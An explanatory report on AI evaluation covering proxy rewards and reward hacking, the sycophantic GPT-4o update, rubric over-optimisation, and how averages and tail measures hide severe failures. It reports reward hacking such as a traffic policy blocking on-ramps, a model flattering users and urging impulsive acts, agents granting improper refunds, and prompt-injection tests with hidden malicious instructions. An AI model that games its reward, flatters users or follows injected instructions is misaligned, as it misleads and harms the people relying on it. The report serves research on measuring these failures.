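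Covering every attribute still limits the damage. The worst point on this frontier has 10 on one attribute and 0 on the others, for a utility of 10, while the worst feasible state has a utility of 0. Cross and colleagues show that a complete proxy can lead to the worst feasible state only if the feasible region has an unusual shape.

### One wrong value

Cross and colleagues also compare people's values and an agent's values state by state, without using attributes. In their example, two trains approach a railway junction, and an agent controls two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. Turning one train causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash.

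| Result | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, but it will cause the crash. The cosine similarity between the two lists of values is 0.77, which might look acceptable, but their correlation is −0.13.

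The researchers prove that if people don't consider any state perfect, a single wrong value is always enough to create a proxy that leads to the worst state. If people consider some states perfect, the agent also has to be wrong about all of those, because otherwise it could choose one of them. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, it takes at least 101 errors.

The correlation gives a warning in the railway example because one wrong value out of four has a large effect. With many more states, the effect almost disappears. Suppose people value 500 states at 0.4, another 500 at 0.8 and one at 0, and the agent agrees except that it values the last state at 1. The correlation is 0.988 and the cosine is 0.999, but the agent still values the worst state most highly. An evaluator who checked 100 states at random would have about a 10% chance of finding this state, while an agent that searches for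 the highest value finds it every time.

The same problem arises in worlds that vary continuously. Evaluators can require that the agent's values almost never differ from people's by more than some small amount. However strict the requirement, some proxy meets it and still leads to the worst state. In the proof, this proxy is people's values with a narrow spike added at the point where they are lowest.

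These theorems show that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The harm also depends on which state the error affects. If the agent instead wrongly gave a 1 to one of the 1,000 ordinary states, chosen at random, people would end up with 0.6 on average, which is less than the 0.8 they could have had but not a catastrophe.

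Optimising less hard also helps. The researchers recommend designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-rated fraction of options instead of always taking the highest-rated one. If the agent chose at random from its 100 top-rated states, it would pick the worst one only 1% of the time, and the average value to people would be 0.792.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal in ordinary use

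Skalse and colleagues (2022) tried to define proxies that no amount of optimisation could exploit, but found that essentially only rescaled copies of the true reward qualify. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a much weaker condition. A reward function is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions produced by a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

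One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is to reduce total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed alone learns to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway then moves freely, while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

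The researchers prove a lower limit on how the true reward can change:

change in true reward ≥ (change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Both changes are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how far the new behaviour departs from the old. For example, if a policy does only a tenth of what the base policy does, but does all of it ten times as often, χ² is 9. The bound doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does.

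We can apply this to the 1,001 states by supposing that the base policy visits them all equally often:

| Agent's choice | χ² | Change in proxy | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top-rated state | 1,000 | +2.00 | −3.01 | −2.99 |
| Random choice from the top-rated 100 | 9.01 | +1.01 | +0.54 | +0.96 |

So the same correlation of 0.988 guarantees an improvement if the agent stays fairly close to ordinary behaviour, but allows a disaster if it doesn't. This bound only requires the two rewards to agree on ordinary behaviour, whereas the STARC bound on regret requires them to be close throughout the environment.

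Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train policies on the proxy minus a penalty that grows with √χ². They tested this in the traffic simulator and four other environments, and measured the true reward:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
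| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it alone did worse than the base policy. Optimising it with the penalty did better than the base policy in every environment, although only slightly for pandemic restrictions and the language model.

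The result depends on what the penalty measures. Developers of language models usually penalise differences in the choices a model makes at each step. With insulin, the effects of slightly smaller doses can add up to dangerous glucose levels. When the researchers penalised only differences in the doses, the result was −74.8, no better than the base policy. The −47.6 came from penalising differences in both the doses and the situations the policy reached.

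These results are somewhat optimistic because the table shows the best of several penalty strengths, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. A developer normally can't do this. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Many different true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. They compared it with the penalty method of Laidlaw and colleagues, on a scale where the base policy scores 0:

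| Environment | Penalty method: true reward | Penalty method: worst case | Robust method: true reward | Robust method: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | −19,600 | 12.70 | −268 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −1.04 | −5,310,000 | 1.25 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | −27.5 | 6,300 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 8.30 | −1.84 | 5.38 | −0.10 |

The robust method greatly improved the worst case in all four environments, but it reduced the true reward by a quarter to a third in the traffic and language-model environments. In the tomato-watering environment, however, the penalty method with a more thoroughly trained estimate of χ² had a slightly better worst case than the robust method (−1.09, compared with −1.37). These figures leave out states that the base policy never reached, and the robust policy entered such states less often.

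All the worst cases in the table are below zero, so even the robust policy might do worse than the base policy. But the least favourable reward can be quite implausible, since it only has to match the proxy's correlation. The researchers acknowledge that preparing for it can make a policy too cautious.

They therefore tried a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The worst case became positive, at 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic. When they tested the same policies on the true reward's features, some of which were missing in training, the worst cases fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the guarantee depended on having a complete list of features.

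Developers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward. In the traffic simulator, the researchers assumed a correlation of 0.3 for one policy and 0.9 for another, then calculated the worst case for both at 0.3. It was −268 for the first policy and −95,100 for the second. Overestimating how well the proxy tracks the goal can therefore remove most of the protection.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

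A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind it at the time, on April 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

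*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The news report *The User Is Always… a Genius!* summarises a later, longer account, in which OpenAI said that adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions had weakened the influence of the other reward models.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 on the existing rewards and 0.5 on a new signal based on users' reactions, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the new signal has a weight of 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.82 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Even if the new signal contains useful information about quality, giving it more weight can change which answer the training favours.

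Offline evaluations before the update's release did not detect the problem. Human testers were told to focus on tone and style, but their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy. Some felt that the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users.

The A/B tests and the new reward both relied on users' immediate reactions. Flattery could raise both, so their agreement was weak evidence that the update was good. A separate score for sycophancy could have revealed the problem, but only if someone had thought to include it. OpenAI's account is its own diagnosis rather than a controlled experiment, so it is only moderate evidence of the cause. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* also quotes the company's conclusion that "better and more comprehensive reward signals" produce better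 models.

### Over-optimising reward models and rubrics

Controlled experiments on language models usually train the model on a proxy score and use a more trusted "gold" score, kept out of training, to stand in for the goal. In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao and colleagues, both scores came from reward models. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model had moved from its original behaviour, and then declined. Gao and colleagues could also predict the peak gold score for proxies of different sizes.

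More recent work finds the same pattern when an AI judge scores answers against a rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and tested them on different sets of questions. In the medical run, the proxy and the gold score rose together for about 240 training steps, until the gold score reached 31.2% and the proxy about 60%. The proxy then kept rising to 72%, while the gold score fell modestly, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. The decline was larger in the science run, where the gold score fell by 22 percentage points from a peak of 67.5%.

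During the same period, the average reward on the training questions was 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run. A developer looking only at those figures would have seen no reason to stop.

When training on a rubric score makes a model's answers worse overall, the cause may be an inaccurate judge or an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these causes by using strong judges that apply the rubric correctly. The judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they compared overall quality without it. The rubric rewarded complete coverage more directly than it penalised long-winded, irrelevant or inaccurate text, so the trained model's answers became more complete but also wordier, less relevant and less accurate. Better judges reduced this effect but did not eliminate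 it. The rubric-free verdicts also came from language models, so they too are only a proxy for quality.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Rubric Dropout randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never optimises the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. Other researchers combine several reward models, but when Liu and colleagues tried this on their language model, the true reward was only slightly higher than the base policy's.

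Developers can also check how accurate the proxy is on the outcomes that optimisation will favour. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the proxy is among high-quality answers, not on how well it agrees with the goal overall. The two can be very different. Across all 1,001 states, the correlation between people's values and the agent's is 0.988, but among the 501 states that the agent rates at 0.8 or higher, it is −1.

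## How averages hide severe failures

An average gives every case the same weight, so one terrible result among many good ones barely changes it. In the earlier example, one wrong value among 1,001 barely lowered the correlation in the same way. Success rates have the same weakness because they are averages of ones and zeros. Evaluators average across topics or groups of users, across test cases, and across repeated runs of one case.

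### Averaging across topics and groups

Suppose the clinic's agent also answers patients' messages. It gets 99% of 900 English messages right, but only 50% of 100 Hindi messages. The overall success rate is 94.1%, far higher than the rate for Hindi speakers. If more English speakers joined the clinic, the overall rate would rise without the agent improving.

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) found large differences between topics. He wrote ten safety policies and used an AI tool to generate 25 prompts for each that might lead a model to break it. He then removed 24 prompts that the tool had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. The mean safety score, the percentage of responses that complied with the policy, was 73.2%.

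The models averaged 95.7% on misinformation but only 24.3% on the privacy and impersonation policy, where none of the 20 models answered safely in most cases. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best overall score, 86.2%, but answered safely in only 10 of the 22 privacy and impersonation cases (45.5%). Without this policy, its average would have been 90.7%.

The privacy scores are low partly because the policy forbids any text falsely attributed to a real person, including some that developers may regard as harmless satire. The prompts were also deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing tool, although a human reviewer agreed with the tool on 93% of a sample of responses. The differences between topics are too large for scoring errors to explain, but the ranking of the models is much less certain, because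 no two models differed significantly after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Averages can also make two risks look equally well controlled. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. The tasks involved either fraud or leaks of sensitive information. To pass, an agent might have to refuse a harmful request or ignore a malicious instruction hidden in a file.

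The average pass rate was about 35% for fraud and about 35% for leaks. But the results varied widely between agents and languages:

| Agent | Lowest pass rate in any language | Highest pass rate in any language | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (larger, closed weights) | 33% | 57% | 46% |
| Model B (smaller, open weights) | 14% | 35% | 23% |

The 35% average is about halfway between the two agents' means and isn't accurate for either. The pass rate in English was slightly above average, at about 40%, but only Model A did better in English than in other languages.

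The pass rate also combines very different failures. On a harmless task, an agent could fail by leaking a password, refusing to help, or using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in technical failures like incorrect tool use, so the pass rates don't show how often the agents did harm. Small differences between languages also mean little, because each agent ran the 156 tasks only once per language, which gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and translation errors added more noise.

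### Averaging across test cases

Suppose one agent completes five of ten tasks and makes no progress on the rest, while another does 90% of the work on all ten. With partial credit, the agents average 50% and 90%. If only finished tasks count, they score 50% and 0%. If the missing 10% of each task is the step that submits a form, the second agent has achieved nothing the user can rely on.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) uses both kinds of score. It has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, emails and bank records, with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the formulas. If sᵢ is the credit for task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks, then

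partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

binary score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

In its best configuration, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% and a binary score of 20.6% for the same runs. It failed to finish about four in five tasks, but earned an average of 43% of the credit on them. The partial score measures how much of the work the agent did, and the binary score measures how often a user could accept the result without finishing or correcting it.

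The choice of score can affect the ranking. GPT-5.5 had a higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% vs. 48.9%), but a lower binary score (13.0% vs. 18.2%). With 108 tasks, neither difference is large enough to show which model is better.

Both scores also average over short and long tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models in that comparison completed any task that would take a person more than 163 minutes.

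Comparing scores from different reports is riskier. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) gives its developer's largest model a partial score of 53.3% and a binary score of 21.2%. Comparing that partial score with Claude Opus 4.8's binary score would show a gap of 33 points, although the two models are within two points of each other when the same type of score is used for both. *RSIAgent* uses a later release of the benchmark and only 82 of the tasks, so even its binary scores are not directly comparable with those in *OSWorld 2.0*.

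### Averaging across repeated runs

Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of runs. The first always completes the same eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the expected results are:

| Measure | Same eight tasks every time | 80% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
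| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Success in all five (pass^5) | 80% | 32.8% |

The clinic could give the first agent the eight tasks it can do and assign the other two to staff. It can't do this with the second agent, because any task might fail. Pass@k is useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has reliable tests. Pass^k is more relevant when an agent acts without review.

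In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They found that agents often failed to repeat their successes and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed.

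If an agent approves a valid refund request in three of five identical conversations, its consistency score is only 0.04. In the table above, the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so this score is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

Kirgis and colleagues report all-of-five results for 13 agents on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, its pass^k for that task is

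C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, if 8 of 10 runs succeed, pass^5 is 56/252, or 22%.

The agents' average pass^5 was 20.8%. The researchers read the logs and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions and "correct" answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Without those tasks, the average was 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty ones. Scores like pass^5, which require success in every run, need carefully checked tasks because a fault that affects only some runs can still make an agent fail the task.

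Even on the corrected tasks, agents with similar pass^5 scores could fail in very different ways. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but on 13 tasks where customers pressed for exceptions, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Weighting failures by harm

Suppose system X fails 50 times in 1,000 runs, each time by putting a date in the wrong format. System Y fails five times, but each failure destroys data. Their success rates are 95% and 99.5%, so Y looks better.

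If each of X's failures does one unit of harm and each of Y's does h units, the total harm is 50 for X and 5h for Y. The two are equal when h is 10, and Y is worse whenever h is greater:

| Harm of one data loss compared with one date error | Total harm, X | Total harm, Y | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 50 | 5 | Y |
| 10 times | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| 100 times | 50 | 500 | X |

The exact ratio often doesn't matter. If a date error takes ten minutes to fix and a data loss takes two eight-hour days, the ratio is 96. X's errors then take about eight hours to fix per 1,000 runs, and Y's take 80. The clinic's estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of almost ten to change the ranking.

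A severity scale can be too narrow to reverse the ranking. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

with severities of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If X's date errors count as low-severity violations, X scores 0.9875 and Y scores 0.995, so Y still looks safer. On this scale, the worst violation is only four times as bad as the mildest, and the ranking reverses only above ten. If the date errors don't count as violations at all, X scores 1 and looks safer. The result depends on where the evaluator draws that line.

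Averaging the safety score with other scores would hide severe failures again. If an agent does catastrophic harm in 1% of runs and is otherwise safe, its safety score is 0.99. In an average of four equally weighted scores, this 0.01 shortfall lowers the result by only 0.0025. The researchers therefore leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate constraint.

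In medicine, severity scores also have to cover harm from doing too little. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI advice on 100 cases adapted from real consultations between doctors and specialists. Three physicians rated how appropriate each possible action was and how much harm could result from taking or omitting it.

Among 20 language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. More than 80% of severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. Recommending nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, but it would have received a perfect safety score if only harmful actions were counted.

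Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise moved it down a level. This probably makes the severe-harm rates too low. But the automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the advice implied it without stating it, which makes the rates too high. The differences between systems are more reliable than the absolute percentages, which assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly and adds nothing.

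### Measures of the tail

Harm weighting requires a number for every kind of failure. Other measures use only the worst results, known as the tail:

- The worst case is the lowest score in any run.
- The worst of k is the lowest score in k attempts at a task, usually averaged over tasks.
- Success on all k is the share of tasks on which every one of k attempts succeeds.
- The 5% quantile is the highest score that the agent reaches in at least 95% of runs.
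- The conditional value at risk at 5% is the mean score in the worst 5% of runs.

Suppose a steady agent scores 1 in 80% of runs and 0.8 in the rest, while an erratic agent scores 1 in 96% of runs and 0 in the rest. A score of at least 0.8 counts as a success, and runs are independent.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Worst case | 0.8 | 0 |
| Worst of five, on average | 0.866 | 0.815 |
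| Success on all five | 100% | 81.5% |
| 5% quantile | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The 5% quantile is higher for the erratic agent because only 4% of its runs fail completely. A quantile can therefore miss failures rarer than its cutoff, and it doesn't measure how bad the results below the cutoff are. Conditional value at risk does, because it averages those results. For the erratic agent, four-fifths of the worst 5% of runs score 0 and one-fifth score 1, so their average is 0.2.

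The worst observed result depends heavily on the number of runs. System Y destroys data in 0.5% of runs, so the chance of seeing this at least once is 4.9% in ten runs and 99.3% in 1,000. A vendor who tests less will usually report a better worst case, so the figure needs the number of runs beside it. Worst-of-k and all-of-k scores need the value of k beside them for the same reason.

### What a test without failures can establish

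If a test finds no severe failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all avoid failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, which for large n is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 runs and 0.3% for 1,000. To show with 95% confidence that an agent destroys data less than once in 10,000 runs, a developer needs about 30,000 runs without a data loss. If one loss occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

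A short test could easily miss system Y's failures. In 100 runs, there is a 61% chance that Y destroys no data, and a tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one data loss.

Testing alone is impractical for very rare disasters. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing through testing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours without such an error. They note that aviation and nuclear engineers also model the ways a system can fail and often add safe modes for uncertain conditions. The clinic could keep a backup that the agent can't alter, which would make data loss less harmful even if the clinic couldn't prove it was rare.

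The bound also assumes that the runs are independent. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues has 1,100 items, made up of 100 cases and ten variants of each. If a model made no severe errors, the upper bound would be about 0.27% if all the items were independent, but about 3% if all versions of a case always gave the same result, because there would effectively be only 100 trials. Running the same few tasks thousands of times gives precise estimates for those tasks but little information about others.

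The test cases also have to resemble real use, and the evaluator has to recognise failures. When humans checked Contreras's scoring, they found that the AI tool had caught 91% of unsafe responses. If a detector misses 9% of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. In the joint testing exercise, two AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language, and were usually more lenient. If such a judge found no failures, that would be much weaker evidence.

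### When the mean is the right measure

Tail measures depend on few observations, so they can change a lot from one test to the next. The standard error of a rare failure rate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures. It is about 14% for X, which had 50 failures, and 45% for Y, which had five. To reduce Y's standard error to 10% of its failure rate, an evaluator would need about 100 failures, which would take about 20,000 runs.

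Other tail measures need large samples too. With 100 runs, the mean of the worst 5% is based on only five runs, and basing it on 100 would take 2,000. If an agent has a pass^5 of 40% on 25 tasks, the standard error is about ten percentage points, and passing one more or one fewer task changes the score by four points.

However, a rough estimate of harm can be enough for a decision. The 95% confidence interval for Y's failures is about 1.6 to 11.6 per 1,000 runs, and for X's it is about 37 to 65. If a date error counts as 1 unit of harm and a data loss as 100, Y causes between 160 and 1,160 units per 1,000 runs, compared with 37 to 65 for X. The evaluator can't say precisely how harmful Y is, but can be confident that it does more harm than X. Y's success rate has a standard error of only 0.2 percentage points, but that precision doesn't help the clinic compare the damage.

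The mean success rate is the right measure when failures do about the same amount of harm, the harms add up, and the test has the same mix of cases as real use. If a clinic's agent sometimes misfiles letters and each mistake takes a minute to correct, the clinic can use the failure rate to estimate how much staff time corrections will take. When failures differ in severity, an organisation that can absorb occasional large losses can use the mean harm instead. A small clinic that could not survive one major data loss also needs to know how likely that loss is.

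Averages are also useful during development, when researchers need to detect small improvements. A binary score gives zero both to an agent that makes no progress and to one that misses only the final check. *OSWorld 2.0* added partial credit for this reason. A developer can use the partial score to see whether a new version gets further through a task, and the binary score to see how often it finishes.

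## Scoring each dimension separately

An evaluator who keeps the profile instead of a total can see which part of an outcome fell short, as with the leak in the clinic's outcome A. To build a profile, the evaluator chooses the dimensions, defines a scale and a source of evidence for each, checks that the dimensions measure different things, and reports the scores with their uncertainty.

### Building a profile

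The dimensions should come from the goal rather than from whatever data are available. The clinic can ask what would make it reject an otherwise perfect migration. A leak would be reason enough, so confidentiality belongs on the list even though it is harder to measure than cost.

Each point on a dimension's scale then needs a definition. For confidentiality, 1 could mean that no unauthorised person was able to open a record, 0.5 that records were exposed but, according to the logs, not opened, and 0 that an outsider obtained at least one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten language models as judges in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that changing the rating scale alone could shift the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. In a separate task, where the models marked answers right or wrong, switching to another judge model changed leniency by up to 56 percentage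 points. Scores from different scales or judges are therefore hard to compare.

Judges that seem equally good can differ greatly in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models mark 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's correlation with human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on average. Using 100 human-marked essays to correct each model's average strictness reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points, which is still large for anyone who needs a pass mark.

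The evidence for a score matters as much as the scale. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out whether a certain page existed in a company's files. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and answered confidently that there was no such page. Two language-model judges gave the answer 0.90 and 0.85. Flynt used the correct answer and the record of the agent's searches to calculate separate scores of 0 for the answer and 0.273 for the search.

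The judges saw only the question and the agent's reply, so the case shows the value of better evidence but leaves open whether judges would fail if they had it. The clinic should score confidentiality from access logs instead of the agent's own report. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) also suggests that language-model judges are more robust on criteria they can check against an external reference.

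Two dimensions with different names may measure the same thing. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) classified the reasoning failures of 12 models by applying tests in a fixed order and giving each failure one label. The most common label seemed to be "compositional collapse", where a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. But the categories overlapped in 50.1% of failures, so the order of the tests decided many of the labels. Swapping two tests changed the most common label for 11 of the 12 models. Scoring every category separately, so that one failure can count in several, avoids this dependence on test order.

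For numerical scores, evaluators can check how strongly the dimensions correlate across many outcomes. A high correlation between completeness and accuracy could mean that the two scores measure the same thing, or that careful agents do well on both. To find out which, the clinic can construct a migration in which every record arrives but some birth dates are wrong. Accuracy should fall and completeness stay at 1.

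Each score also needs its own uncertainty estimate. If the clinic checks 200 random records and 194 are correct, it can report an accuracy of 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 94 to 99%. Language-model judges also need a separate reliability figure for each dimension. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), a paper on explanations of software failures, judges agreed with people on 74 to 88% of items for causes and suggested actions, but only about 58% for brevity.

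Repeating the test removes only some kinds of error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found two judges that gave nearly the same verdicts each time but were severely biased by the order of the answers. A narrow interval from repeated verdicts would show that such a judge is consistent, not that it is accurate.

### Pareto dominance

One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. In the clinic's case, the comparisons are:

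| Pair | First is better on | Second is better on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Completeness, accuracy, punctuality, cost | Confidentiality | Neither dominates |
| B and C | All five | None | B dominates C |
| A and C | Completeness, accuracy, punctuality, cost | Confidentiality | Neither dominates |

The clinic can discard C because B is better in every respect. The remaining options, A and B, form the Pareto frontier. A bad option can be on the frontier. If B were unavailable, C would join A there because C scores 0.2 on confidentiality and A scores 0, even though C did badly on everything.

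Dominance has an important advantage over cosine similarity and averages because it depends only on which score is higher. The clinic could score confidentiality from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, or stretch one part of the scale, and the table above would stay the same. The clinic also doesn't have to decide how much a leak matters compared with a late finish. The disadvantage is that in many comparisons neither option dominates the other.

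*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, using people's votes on pairs of answers. It removes a model only if another scores strictly higher on every objective. With code, mathematics and instruction-following as the objectives, three models remained, and a buyer would still have to choose among them.

### Why profiles often give no ranking

Suppose two systems differ on k dimensions, each system is equally likely to be ahead on any dimension, and the dimensions are independent. The chance that the first system is ahead on all of them is (1/2)ᵏ, and the second has the same chance. The probability that one dominates the other is therefore

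2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1−k)

If two systems are equally likely to score higher on any dimension, and the dimensions are independent, the chance that one system scores higher on all of them is 50% for two dimensions, 6.25% for five and 0.2% for ten. A buyer comparing ten such systems has 45 pairs to consider. With five dimensions, one system will score higher on all of them in about three of those pairs. With ten dimensions, this will usually not happen in any pair.

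Real dimensions are rarely independent, because a capable agent tends to do well on several. Suppose that each advantage is the sum of a general part shared by all dimensions and a part specific to that dimension, and that both parts follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Any two advantages then have a correlation of 0.5, and the probability of dominance across k dimensions is 2/(k + 1), which is 33% for five dimensions and 18% for ten. Trade-offs instead make dominance less likely. If every gain in speed reduces accuracy, neither of two systems subject to that trade-off can dominate the other.

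Dominance can be common when the dimensions are closely related, as with tests of computer code. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) compared groups of eight answers to the same programming problem, treating each test as a dimension. On two sets of problems, only about 14 to 23% of the groups contained two answers with different results where neither dominated the other. On a third set, with three tests per problem, at most about 7% did.

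Part of the reason is that a test can only be passed or failed, so ties are common, and a tie on one test doesn't prevent one answer from dominating another. If answers pass each of three independent tests half the time, only 28% of pairs will have different results with neither answer dominating. Without ties, the figure would be 75%. Finely graded scores, such as the clinic's, will usually produce fewer ties and therefore less dominance.

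Measurement error can also hide real dominance. Suppose one agent is better on all five dimensions, and a test has an independent 90% chance of identifying the better agent on each. The measured profiles will show dominance in only 59% of tests. With ten dimensions, the figure falls to 35%.

Treating small differences as ties can make rankings inconsistent. If three agents score 0.80, 0.77 and 0.74 and the clinic ignores gaps below 0.04, the first ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first beats the third. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) therefore calculates dominance from the exact scores and reports the uncertainty alongside it. It also compares only scores measured in the same context.

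### What a total can conceal

In *ADMITBench*, Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting a list of checks instead of a single leaderboard score. Their framework evaluates the advice that language models give to industrial plant operators. A model may correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor and still recommend an action that breaks a procedure, exceeds its authority or comes too late. Or it may miss the fault but sensibly advise the operator to wait or ask for help. The framework therefore scores the diagnosis separately from the proposed action.

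It has seven levels of checks:

- whether the record of the proposed action is complete and valid
- whether the evidence supports it
- whether the model understood the hazard
- whether the plant's rules permit the action
- whether a simulation or a set of rules predicts unacceptable physical consequences
- how useful the action is
- whether a reviewer can reconstruct the verdict

An action receives a total only if it passes the first five levels. The total weights evidence at 15%, understanding of the hazard at 15%, permissibility at 20%, physical consequences at 30% and usefulness at 20%. Suppose one action gets full marks except for 0.6 on physical consequences, because its safety margin is thin, and another gets full marks except for 0.4 on usefulness. Both total 0.88, but an operator would want to know which action has the thin safety margin.

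Misra and colleagues recommend publishing the separate results and testing whether other reasonable weights would change the comparison. They report every failed check, not just the first, so the order of the checks doesn't hide other faults. *ADMITBench* reports no results for any model and covers only two kinds of plant, so it argues for profiles but gives no evidence that they lead to better decisions.

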